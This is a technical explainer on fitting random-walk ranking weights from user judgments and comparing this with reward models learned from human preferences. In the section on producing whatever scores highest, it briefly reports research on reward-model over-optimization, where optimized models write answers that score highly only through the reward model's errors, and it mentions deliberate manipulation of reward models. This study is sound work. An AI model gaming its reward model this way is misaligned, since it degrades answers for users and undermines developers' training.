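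Many systems do not learn edge weights at all. *GAAMA* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, runs personalized PageRank with one base weight per edge type, read from a table. *GraphER* (2026), a method for reranking search results, has users specify the link weights in advance and does not tune them.

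## Fitting the weights by gradient descent through the random walk

The usual alternative to the rule for marked results is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers a loss, a number measuring how badly the weights fit the judgments. This is harder for a random walk than for most models because a weight affects the loss only through the walk scores, and each item's score depends on the scores of other items.

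### The cost

Suppose that in each judgment a user prefers some item a to some item b. The weights violate the judgment if b has the higher walk score. Since users contradict one another, the program allows violations and charges for them:

cost = complexity + λ · Σ loss(r(b) − r(a))

The sum runs over all judgments. The loss grows as b gets further ahead of a. The complexity term grows as the weights move away from a simple default, such as equal weights, so the objective favors the simplest of the weights that fit the judgments equally well. λ sets the balance between fitting the judgments and keeping the weights simple.

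The preferences can also come from friendships instead of search results. *Supervised Random Walks* (Backstrom and Leskovec, 2010) uses a cost function of this form to suggest friends on a social network. The walk always restarts at one user, *a* is a person she later befriended, and *b* is a person she did not.

### How a score changes with a weight

To lower the cost, the program needs to know how much each score would change if it raised a weight slightly. Write r′(v) for the rate at which the score of v changes, and P′(u→v) for the rate at which the link probability changes. Differentiating the stationary equation gives

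r′(v) = (1 − α) · Σ [ r′(u) · P(u→v) + r(u) · P′(u→v) ]

The restart term disappears because it does not depend on the weight. Of the two remaining terms, r(u) · P′(u→v) is the direct effect of the surfer following the link from u to v more or less often. The term r′(u) · P(u→v) is the indirect effect, the part of the change in u's own score that passes to v.

To find P′, suppose each link has a strength a(u→v), and let S(u) be the total strength of the links that leave u. Then P(u→v) = a(u→v)/S(u), and the quotient rule gives

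P′(u→v) = [ a′(u→v) · S(u) − a(u→v) · S′(u) ] / S(u)²

The unknown rates r′ appear on both sides of their equation, as the scores do in the stationary equation, so repetition solves both. The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the walk scores r by repeating the stationary equation until they settle.
2. Set r′ to 0 for every item.
3. Put r′ into the right-hand side of its equation, and repeat with the result until it settles. Do this for each weight.
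4. Compute the slope of the cost. Each judgment contributes λ times the slope of the loss times r′(b) − r′(a), and the complexity term adds its own slope.
5. Move each weight a small step against its slope, and return to step 1.

In the three-item graph, r(q) is 0.556, and raising w increases P(q→A) and decreases P(q→B) at the same rate. The equations become

r′(q) = 0.8 · (r′(A) + r′(B))

r′(A) = 0.8 · (w · r′(q) + 0.556)

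r′(B) = 0.8 · ((1 − w) · r′(q) − 0.556)

Starting from zeros, the first pass gives 0 for q, 0.444 for A and −0.444 for B, which agrees with the formula r(A) = 0.444w, and further passes change nothing. Changes take slightly longer to spread in larger graphs. Bogolubsky, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Supervised PageRank with Gradient-Based and Gradient-Free Optimization Methods*, use a version of this iteration whose total error in the scores after N steps is at most 2 · (1 − α)^(N+1). With α = 0.2, 34 steps bring the error below 0.001 for a graph of any size. They prove a similar guarantee for the rates.

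Gradient descent settles on the right weight if the cost has its minimum there. Seven of the ten users in the previous section prefer A. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that Luce's rule gives to each judgment, the average cost over the ten users is −0.7 · ln(w) − 0.3 · ln(1 − w). At w = 0.5 its slope is −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.58. The next values are 0.63 and 0.66, and w settles at 0.7. Starting from 0.25, w first rises to 0.49 and then also approaches 0.7, whereas under the rule for marked results the outcome depended on the starting point.

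### One weight for each edge type

The program can learn either a few weights that apply to the whole graph or a separate weight for every link. Chakrabarti describes a method of the first kind, which he and Agarwal published in 2006. ObjectRank splits the weight of an edge type among a node's links of that type, but in this method each link gets the type's full strength β. So if citations and authors have equal weights, a paper with ten references and one author passes ten times as much score to its references together as to its author.

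The complexity term adds up the squared differences between the weights of different edge types. Without any judgments, the program therefore makes all weights equal, which gives ordinary PageRank. Only the ratios between weights affect the walk, so the method requires every weight to be at least 1. Otherwise the program could make the differences arbitrarily small by shrinking all the weights together.

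In the three-item graph, a w of 0.7 corresponds to strengths of 2.33 for "cites" and 1 for "shares an author", which gives a squared-difference penalty of about 1.8. A w of 0.9 corresponds to strengths of 9 and 1, which gives a penalty of 64. One judgment for A fits any w above 0.5, but the penalty is much larger for extreme values.

### A function of each link's features

Backstrom and Leskovec instead compute each link's strength from its features. For a friendship, these include its age and how likely the two people are to communicate in a given week. The program multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results, and applies an exponential or logistic function to make the strength positive. Both functions worked about equally well. The complexity term is the sum of the squared weights, which again favors a walk that treats all links alike.

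In this scheme, an edge type is a feature that is 1 for links of that type and 0 for the rest. Features can also distinguish links of the same type, such as an old friendship and a new one, and the number of weights still doesn't grow with the graph.

### A separate flow on every link

Backstrom and Leskovec warn that choosing each link's probability freely would make the task trivial and lead to drastic overfitting. Agarwal and Chakrabarti had tried a similar approach in 2007, with a safeguard. Chakrabarti explains that their method learns a flow for each link, the share of all the surfer's moves that go along it. An item's score is the total flow into it. The flows into and out of each item must be equal, and the right share must go to restarts.

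Many sets of flows meet these conditions, so the method looks for flows p that satisfy the judgments while staying close to the flows q in ordinary PageRank. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), which is 0 when the two sets are equal. Unlike the objective for edge-type weights, this divergence is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

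The drawback is the number of flows to fit, since the ObjectRank bibliography had only eight edge-type weights but 101,500 links. If a user prefers one paper to another, the program can satisfy that preference by diverting flow on a few links near the two papers. The effect fades with distance, so a paper far from every judged paper keeps roughly its PageRank score. Such a method can fit almost any training judgments and still rank badly elsewhere. An edge-type weight can't be adjusted for one pair of papers alone, which makes it harder to fit but lets a judgment in one part of the graph improve the ranking in another.

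Agarwal and Chakrabarti tested the flow method by hiding a preference in the graph. They raised the share of restarts that landed on a small group of items and recomputed the PageRank scores. They then gave the program pairs of items ordered by the new scores, some whose order had changed and some whose order had not, and counted how many of a separate set of pairs it put in the wrong order.

The researchers compared the flow method with one that gives each item a score directly and penalises score differences between linked items. The flow method did worse at first, but it did better once they required the preferred item to win by a margin instead of tying. A fixed margin could be impossible to reach, because all flows add up to 1 and a typical item receives very little. They solved this by letting the total flow exceed 1 and penalising the excess.

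Error rates ranged from about 20% to 45%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training and test pairs came from the same graph and the same hidden change, so many test items were probably close to training items. This favours a method that learns locally, and the error would presumably be higher on more distant items.

### Supervised random walks on artificial graphs

Backstrom and Leskovec first checked whether their method could recover weights they had chosen. They generated 100 graphs of 10,000 items, in which each new item linked to three existing ones. Each link had two random features, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. Its strength was exp(x₁ − x₂), so the true weights were 1 and −1. They ran the walk with these strengths from one of the oldest items. The preferred items were the top-scoring ones that the starting item did not already link to. The program learned from 50 graphs and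 then predicted the preferred items in the other 50.

With accurate features, the program recovered the weights almost exactly and made perfect predictions. The more random noise the researchers then added to the features, the closer to 0 the learned weights became. When the noise variance reached about 1.5, the true weights gave worse predictions than ignoring the features.

This happens because using the true weights gives the noise in each feature as much weight as the information. With a noise variance of 1.5, the errors in the two features typically multiply or divide a link's strength by between five and six. Only 40% of the variance in each measured feature is then real, so it makes sense to give the features less weight. The same should apply to a bibliography with many citation errors. An expert could judge correctly how much a citation is worth and still give the recorded citations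 too much weight.

In a second version, the researchers drew the preferred items at random, with probabilities equal to their walk scores. The learned weights now predicted the preferences better than the true weights that had generated them, even without noise in the features. The learned weights were again smaller than the true ones.

### Supervised random walks on real networks

The largest real test used the Facebook network of Iceland, with 174,000 people, to predict whom 200 active users would befriend between November 2009 and January 2010. Backstrom and Leskovec considered only friends of friends, who accounted for 92% of new friendships, and dropped anyone with fewer than four mutual friends. This left an average of 1,987 candidates per user, of whom the user befriended about 44. They trained on half the users and tested on the other half. They also predicted new co-authors in four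 fields of physics.

The table shows results for Facebook and one of the physics fields, high-energy phenomenology. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen new friend or co-author ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so guessing gives 0.5. "Hits" is the number of correct predictions among the top 20.

| Method | Facebook AUC | Facebook hits | Physics AUC | Physics hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
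| Walk with equal link strengths | 0.817 | 6.8 | 0.638 | 3.4 |
| Logistic regression on hand-made features | 0.817 | 7.5 | 0.674 | 3.8 |
| Supervised walk, one set of weights | 0.825 | 6.9 | 0.700 | 4.2 |
| Supervised walk, separate weights by distance | 0.828 | 7.6 | 0.712 | 4.2 |

Twenty random candidates would contain about 0.4 new friends on Facebook and 1.7 new co-authors in physics, so all the methods do much better than chance. In physics, learning the weights clearly helped. On Facebook, a single set of eight weights barely improved on equal strengths. Most of the gain in hits there came from learning a separate set for each of six kinds of links, defined by how far their ends were from the user. This raised the number of weights to 48 and the training time from 96 minutes to 13 hours.

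The supervised walk had a higher AUC than logistic regression in all five networks, but the two were statistically tied on hits, which matter more when a website shows only a few suggestions. The walk's practical advantage is that it doesn't need hand-designed measures of how closely two people are connected. Learning the strengths also made the choice of restart probability less important. A value of 0.3 worked best with equal strengths, but anything from 0.3 to 0.7 worked about equally well with learned ones.

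The learned weights had plausible meanings. On Facebook, the largest concerned time, since someone who has just made a friend has probably also met some of that friend's friends. Suppose two of your contacts both know a third person. If the two contacts also know each other, you are about 50% more likely to befriend that person on Facebook, but 37% less likely to start collaborating with that person in the co-authorship networks. This difference would be hard to guess, and an expert who copied weights from one network to the other could easily have got it wrong.

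The Facebook data have a problem similar to position bias. Facebook already suggested friends, and Backstrom and Leskovec report that its suggestions led to a significant fraction of new friendships. The program may therefore have partly learned whom Facebook suggested. Training also treated everyone the user did not befriend as a worse choice, including people whose profiles she never saw.

### Why researchers disagree about the loss

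Chakrabarti reports that Huber loss works well for learning edge-type weights. The loss is 0 if the preferred item is ahead. If it is behind, the loss grows with the square of the gap while the gap is small, and linearly after that. In his tests, the weights that minimised Huber loss were close to those that violated the fewest judgments.

Backstrom and Leskovec tried Huber loss and squared loss, and found that neither made predictions much better than equal link strengths did. The program successfully lowered the loss, but the ranking hardly improved. Only the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney (WMW) loss helped:

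loss(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/b))

Here x is r(b) − r(a), and the width in the denominator, also called b, is a constant. If the width is small, the loss is close to 1 for almost every violated judgment and close to 0 for almost every satisfied one, so it roughly counts violations, as AUC does.

The table shows how much the choice of loss can matter. For the ten users who split 7 to 3 for A, it gives the w that minimises each loss with no complexity term.

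| Loss | Best w |
|---|---|
| Huber, no margin | 0.5 |
| Squared, with a margin of 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Squared, with a margin of 0.444 | 0.7 |
| WMW | 1 |
| Luce's rule | 0.7 |

A margin is the lead that the preferred item needs before the loss falls to 0. Without a margin, Huber loss is 0 for every user when A and B tie, so the minority can keep w at 0.5. WMW loss depends mostly on how many users prefer each item. Since seven users prefer A and three prefer B, it pushes w to 1 unless the complexity term stops it. That is harmless if only the order matters, but it makes w useless as a measure of how strongly users prefer A.

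The difference in results may come from the data. Lao and Cohen (2010), in *Fast Query Execution for Retrieval Models Based on Path-Constrained Random Walks*, point out that Agarwal and colleagues trained their 2006 method on orders that came from artificially altered walks rather than real relevance judgments. If the tests of Huber loss used similar data, some set of weights could satisfy every judgment, and both the Huber loss and the number of violations would be 0 at those weights. On Facebook, any choice of weights violates some judgments. Huber loss penalizes large gaps heavily, so a few high-scoring people whom the user did not befriend can outweigh many small mistakes.

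The two versions of Huber loss also differ. Chakrabarti's is exactly 0 for every satisfied judgment, and he reports that another common loss, log(1 + e^x), did not work well because it lacks this property. Walk scores are so small that log(1 + e^x) is almost a straight line over the range that matters. In the three-item graph, its slope for a judgment violated by 0.356 is only 1.4 times its slope for one satisfied by the same amount. Much of the optimization then goes toward widening score gaps that are already large enough.

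Backstrom and Leskovec's Huber and squared losses have a margin, so they can have the same problem. The candidates' scores add up to 1, so the average score on Facebook is about 0.0005. If the margin was much larger than that, these losses had almost the same slope for satisfied and violated judgments. This explanation seems at least as likely as the difference in data, and running both versions of Huber loss on the same real judgments would help to tell the two explanations apart.

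A lower loss does not by itself show that a ranking has improved. Bogolubsky and colleagues, for example, trained and tested with squared loss and compared their methods only by that loss.

### Getting stuck, and fitting without a gradient

With edge-type weights or link features, the cost is generally not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Backstrom and Leskovec run it from several starting points and keep the best result, although on their artificial graphs every start led to the same weights. Chakrabarti recommends combining gradient descent with a grid search, which tries values at regular intervals. A grid search is practical for a handful of edge types but not for 48 weights.

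Gradient descent can also stall where the loss is flat, especially with WMW loss. Suppose a user prefers A, w is 0.1 and the width is 0.02. B leads by 0.356, and the loss is so close to 1 that its slope is below one millionth. The program therefore barely changes w, even though the ranking badly violates the user's judgment. A larger width would give a usable slope, but the loss would no longer count violations accurately.

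Bogolubsky and colleagues compared gradient descent with a method that needs only the walk scores, not their derivatives. This second method computes the loss at the current weights and again after a small step in a random direction. It then moves the weights in that direction if the loss fell, or in the opposite direction if it rose, by an amount that depends on the size of the change.

They tested this on 600 queries from a commercial search engine. The items were pages users visited after a query, and the links were moves from one page to the next. The program learned 52 weights for link features and 26 for page features, and the page weights determined where restarts landed. Gradient descent reduced the average loss on the full test set from 0.00330 to 0.00295 in 12 steps, and the random method reduced it to 0.00292 in a million steps. The difference between the two methods was statistically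 significant but only about 1%, and the random method took well over a thousand times as many walk computations.

This experiment also provides little evidence about learning link weights in particular. The graphs had about 11,700 pages in total but only 7,500 links, so the restarts must have determined much of the ranking.

### Learning restarts or whole paths

A program can also learn how often the walk restarts. Jin, Jung and Kang (2017), in *Supervised and Extended Restart in Random Walks for Ranking and Link Prediction*, keep the link probabilities fixed and learn a separate restart probability for each item. A surfer who reaches an item unlike those the user prefers is then more likely to jump back, and so spends less time in that part of the graph. They minimise WMW loss plus a complexity term that pulls all the restart probabilities towards a common value.

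On one citation network, this raised mean average precision, which rewards placing correct items near the top, by 15.8% over supervised random walks. Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to having one parameter per item, which is more than a few feature weights but far fewer than one per pair of items. However, supervised random walks depend heavily on which link features they receive, so different features might have narrowed the gap. The restart probabilities are also specific to one starting item and learned from that item's own likes and dislikes, so they don't help someone who has given no feedback. Edge-type weights learned from other users would still apply to that person.

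Lao and Cohen address a different limit, which is that an edge type can be useful in some contexts but not in others. Suppose a program recommends papers to cite and knows the current year. Papers published that year are mostly poor suggestions, but the papers they cite are often good ones. The walk reaches both groups through the same "published in" links, so raising the weight of those links to favor the cited papers also raises the score of every paper from that year.

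Lao and Cohen therefore give a weight to each sequence of edge types, up to three or four links long. An item's score is

score(v) = Σ θ(path) · h(path, v)

where h is the chance that a surfer who must follow that sequence ends at v. An ordinary walk is a special case in which each path's weight is the product of the weights of its links. If those weights are at most 1, the path from a year to its papers and on to their references can never have a higher weight than the path that stops at the papers. Separate path weights remove this restriction and can even be negative. They also make fitting easier, because the score is now a simple weighted sum and the usual logistic cost is convex.

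Lao and Cohen tested this on two collections of biology papers, using the citations, authors and genes in existing papers as the correct answers. They report that path weights significantly outperformed learned edge-type weights. Computing exact answers was slow, taking up to 2.7 seconds per query, but following a random sample of surfers made queries 10 to 100 times faster with little loss of accuracy.

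In *Learning to Rank Typed Graph Walks*, Minkov and Cohen (2007) found a similar advantage for paths in searches of personal email. They compared gradient descent on edge-type weights with reordering the original walk's results according to the sequences of links that led to them. Reordering usually worked better. However, their gradient method tried to bring the score of every correct item to 1, even though the scores of all items add up to 1. A better loss might have narrowed the gap. The best results often came from tuning the edge-type weights first and then reordering the walk's results.

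## How fitting a reward model from human preferences compares

To fit a reward model, a developer has a language model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The reward model learns from many such judgments to score any answer to any prompt. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The judgments have the same form as those about search results, with prompts in place of queries and answers in place of items.

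### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score, its reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward(y) − reward(z))))

If two answers have equal rewards, people prefer each half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, they prefer it 95% of the time.

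The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to all the observed judgments together. If the judgments are independent, it is the product of their separate probabilities, so a program can maximise it by minimising

loss = −Σ ln P(preferred answer beats the other)

In the previous section, seven of ten users preferred A, and gradient descent on this loss led to w = 0.7. In a reward model, the same split gives A a reward lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

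A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it computes the reward from the text. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the developer takes a trained language model and adds a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss.

The judgments determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities the same, so a reward of 2 doesn't mean an answer is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out that this makes it hard to set a minimum score for acceptable answers. Its method learns a probability for each of several quality ratings, partly from answers that annotators have labelled good, normal or bad. Walk scores have a similar weakness, since an item can rank first just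 because the others are worse.

### The same fit in the example graph

If an item's reward is the natural logarithm of its walk score, the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the logarithm. This leaves Luce's rule, and the probability that a user prefers A to B is again w. With 70 of 100 judgments for A, the walk scores are 0.311 and 0.133. Their logarithms differ by 0.85, the same lead that the reward model gives A. In this graph, both fits return the share of judgments for A.

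The two methods give different results when the graph is too simple to fit the judgments. Suppose users prefer A to both B and C 70% of the time, and choose C and B equally often, in the graph with the second citation, where A and C split w equally. The table compares the best fit with free scores to the best fit with a single weight, given the same number of judgments on each pair.

| Preference | Users | Free Bradley–Terry scores | Walk scores (w = 0.75) |
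|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| C over B | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| A over C | 70% | 70% | 50% |

No value of w can separate A from C, because the surfer reaches both by the same kind of link. The program therefore fits w to the average of 70% and 50%, and the judgments between A and C have no effect on w. However, the walk can score a fourth paper that q cites before anyone has judged it, which is impossible with free scores. A reward model can also score an unjudged answer, but it generalises from the answer's words instead of its links.

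### A random walk over the comparisons

Walk scores can also estimate Bradley–Terry scores directly. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, connect two items if someone has compared them, and send a surfer from loser to winner. From item i, she moves to item j with probability

(share of comparisons between i and j that j won) / d

where d is the largest number of opponents that any item has. Otherwise she stays where she is. An item scores highly if it beats many others, or if it beats items that themselves score highly.

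Suppose there are only two items, A and B, and 70% of judgments favor A. The surfer then moves from B to A with probability 0.7 and from A to B with probability 0.3. In the long run she spends 70% of her time at A, because the rate of moves from A to B (0.7 · 0.3) then equals the rate of moves back (0.3 · 0.7). The same balance holds for any number of items. If items i and j have values a and b under Luce's rule, and the surfer's time at each item is proportional to its value, then moves from i to j and from j to i are both proportional to a · b/(a + b), so the share of time she spends at each item does not change. With unlimited judgments from people who follow the rule, the walk scores are therefore exactly proportional to the values.

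With finite data they are only estimates. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found about the same error for this walk as for maximum likelihood. Both did better than a Borda count, which scores each item by the share of its comparisons that it won. Repeating each comparison more times never eliminated the Borda count's error, presumably because it gives an item as much credit for beating a weak opponent as for beating a strong one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) still uses Rank Centrality as one of its baselines for combining pairwise preferences in AI feedback.

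In this graph, the judgments are the links, so there are no edge-type weights to learn, and an item that nobody has compared has no score. In a graph of citations or hyperlinks, the links exist before any user gives an opinion, and the judgments only determine how much each type of link counts.

Sparse feedback can also make scores too extreme. If one user has compared A with B and preferred A, the surfer can never leave A and so spends all her time there. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding one imaginary win for each item in every compared pair. A then has two wins out of three, and its share of the surfer's time falls to 67%. The complexity term in the methods for edge-type weights has a similar stabilizing effect.

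### A few weights or a large network

ObjectRank's bibliographic graph had eight weights, while the reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A reward model can learn preferences unrelated to links, such as a liking for clear explanations, but it needs more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, that paper's reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

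A reward model scores each answer alone. Adding a third answer to the pool doesn't change the rewards of the first two, and anyone with the model can recompute a reward from the prompt and the answer. In a graph, adding the second citation halves A's walk score even though A itself hasn't changed. Because the score depends on links, the walk can use evidence outside an item's own text, as when ObjectRank found the "data cube" paper, but people can also change an item's score without changing the item.

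Because the scores in a graph-based ranking depend on one another, gradient descent on edge-type weights requires solving a second set of equations for the whole graph. By contrast, computing how a reward changes with the reward model's parameters requires only the neural network and one answer.

A walk score is easier to explain, however, than a reward model's. The explaining subgraph of Varadarajan and colleagues shows which links carried the score to an item, though it leaves out some paths. Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one, but the critique may not be a good reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human-written ones. In most of the models tested, 20–30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro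 and 44% for one smaller model.

Wang and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final choice, because a model can guess between two answers and be right half the time. Their percentages depend on another language model's comparison of the critiques, which could count a sound objection as a flaw if no human annotator raised it. They checked this method on only 49 examples, where its best versions were right more than 90% of the time.

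### Producing whatever scores highest

A search engine uses its scores to sort items that already exist. A developer uses a reward model to change what an AI system writes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective, which the developer maximises:

average reward − β · KL(new model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original model's. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. Best-of-n is a simpler method that does not change the language model. It samples n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Its divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

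Both methods search for answers with high rewards, and some answers have high rewards because of errors in the reward model. If the search goes on long enough, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgments are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the curves well:

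best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, penalizing divergence worked no better than stopping earlier.

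Random error alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with higher learned rewards then still picks better answers on average, but the true reward rises only half as much as the learned one. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better among those that people judged, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

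The noise part of this argument also applies to sorted results, because taking the top item from a pool is the same as best-of-n. The first result of 10,000 is therefore likely to have a score that is somewhat too high. The collapse is less likely in a fixed pool because no program is creating new items to exploit the ranking's mistakes, although the owners of items may do so.

Real judges may prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this further source of error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. It also did not cover AI systems that deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the researchers thought their models were too weak to do.

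*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimization in methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences. The formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The tests used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the true reward.

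### How much optimization the judgments can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

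M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 · ln n) standard deviations above the average. Even a developer who knew the exact value of every compared answer could not expect to do better than the best of about 2pM draws. The other limit, K, applies because finding the best of many answers requires moving away from the original model's usual answers.

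The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. If it is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by only 1.4. The formula also suggests that optimization should increase only slowly, with K growing roughly as ln(pM). With best-of-n, the number of candidate answers can then grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons, but increasing it faster risks over-optimization.

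Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data M, they found the best gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. With the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these gains, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

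They then repeated the test with random errors. The simulated annotator chose according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always preferring the better answer, so about 101,000 of the 300,000 labels (33.6%) favored the worse answer. The slow growth persisted, and the same type of curve explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest model. A curve in ln M explained 95.4%, so this test doesn't establish which of the two is right.

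Learning continued even when a third of the labels were wrong, which is encouraging. However, these errors were most common when the two answers were similar in quality, where a mistake does little harm, and they weren't biased towards any particular answer. The same number of planted judgments could do much more damage.

The gains are also a best case, because Aouad and colleagues found the best number of candidates using the gold model, which a real developer would not have. They added data by adding prompts, so the smallest set covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They suggest testing human preferences and actual training of the language model next.

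### When people do not follow the model

Cycles are one kind of preference that no set of scores can fit. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many judgments are collected.

A reward model can fit human preferences exactly only if the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this condition holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently of each other. It may fail if an annotator creates the better answer by editing the worse one, since the two then depend on each other.

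When the condition fails, the program finds the closest Bradley–Terry match. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this match minimises the average divergence between the real and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed the model and by 6.6 points when they did not. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so the model can be wrong even when the scores converge.

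The weighting also affects edge-type weights. In the graph with the second citation, w was 0.75 when the operator collected equally many judgments on A against B and on C against B. If she collects three times as many on A against B, the average preference rises from 60% to 65% and w rises to 0.79, even though no user's preferences have changed. Collecting more judgments in the same ratio would leave w at 0.79.

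Choosing pairs well also helps a reward model to generalise. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. They also measured connectivity, which is high if the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test.

| Training data | Average lead of preferred answer | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
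|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite smaller leads, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. The other two may also have done worse because they concentrate on safety and so differ more from the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity of all but still slightly beat HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of similarity to the test data.

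### When people disagree with one another

Even if each person's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, those of the population as a whole may not. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups read summaries, with the following rewards:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
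|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but a model fitted to the pooled judgments ranks them first. The first group strongly prefers long summaries to medium ones, but each comparison counts as one vote regardless of how strongly a person feels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, medium beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time, a small lead that can be detected with enough data.

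Shirali and colleagues show that, in general, a pooled fit with enough data ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons that each would win against the alternatives in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on those alternatives. In another of their examples, raising the share of one mediocre answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found similar reversals using a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car.

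Anonymous judgments on pairs do not contain enough information to separate the groups afterwards. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such judgments reveal only the overall balance of preference on each pair. The table gives three possible explanations for the 70 to 30 split for A, and how often two answers to the same question would differ under each.

| Users | Two different users | The same user asked twice |
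|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| Three quarters pick A 90% of the time, the rest 10% | 42% | 18% |
| 40% always pick A, the rest see no difference and guess | 42% | 30% |

Anonymous judgments look identical in all three cases, so the fit gives w = 0.7 in each, and collecting more judgments of the same kind cannot tell the cases apart. This weight is a fair summary of the users in the first case, but it suits nobody in the second, where most users want w = 0.9 and the rest want 0.1.

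Asking the same people twice helps. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two columns measures lasting disagreement between users. The gap is 0 in the first case and 24 points in the second. The operator also has to let users say when they see no difference, because their guesses could otherwise look like weak preferences. In simulations, only repeated questions combined with a "no preference" option reliably identified the right explanation. Real users may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

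There are other ways to get the missing information. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that anonymous judgments can identify types of annotators only if they rank three or more answers. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each judgment to just one other by the same person allows a partial correction towards the average reward. A full correction is harder, and they conclude that using the data efficiently requires separate reward models for different users, which take a lot of computation to train and a lot of space to store.

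A ranking with a few edge-type weights has an advantage here, because storing eight weights per user takes almost no space and ScaleRank makes personal rankings quick to compute. But the operator then has to fit those eight weights to one person's judgments, and that person may have given only a handful.

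## What few judgments and random errors do to the weights

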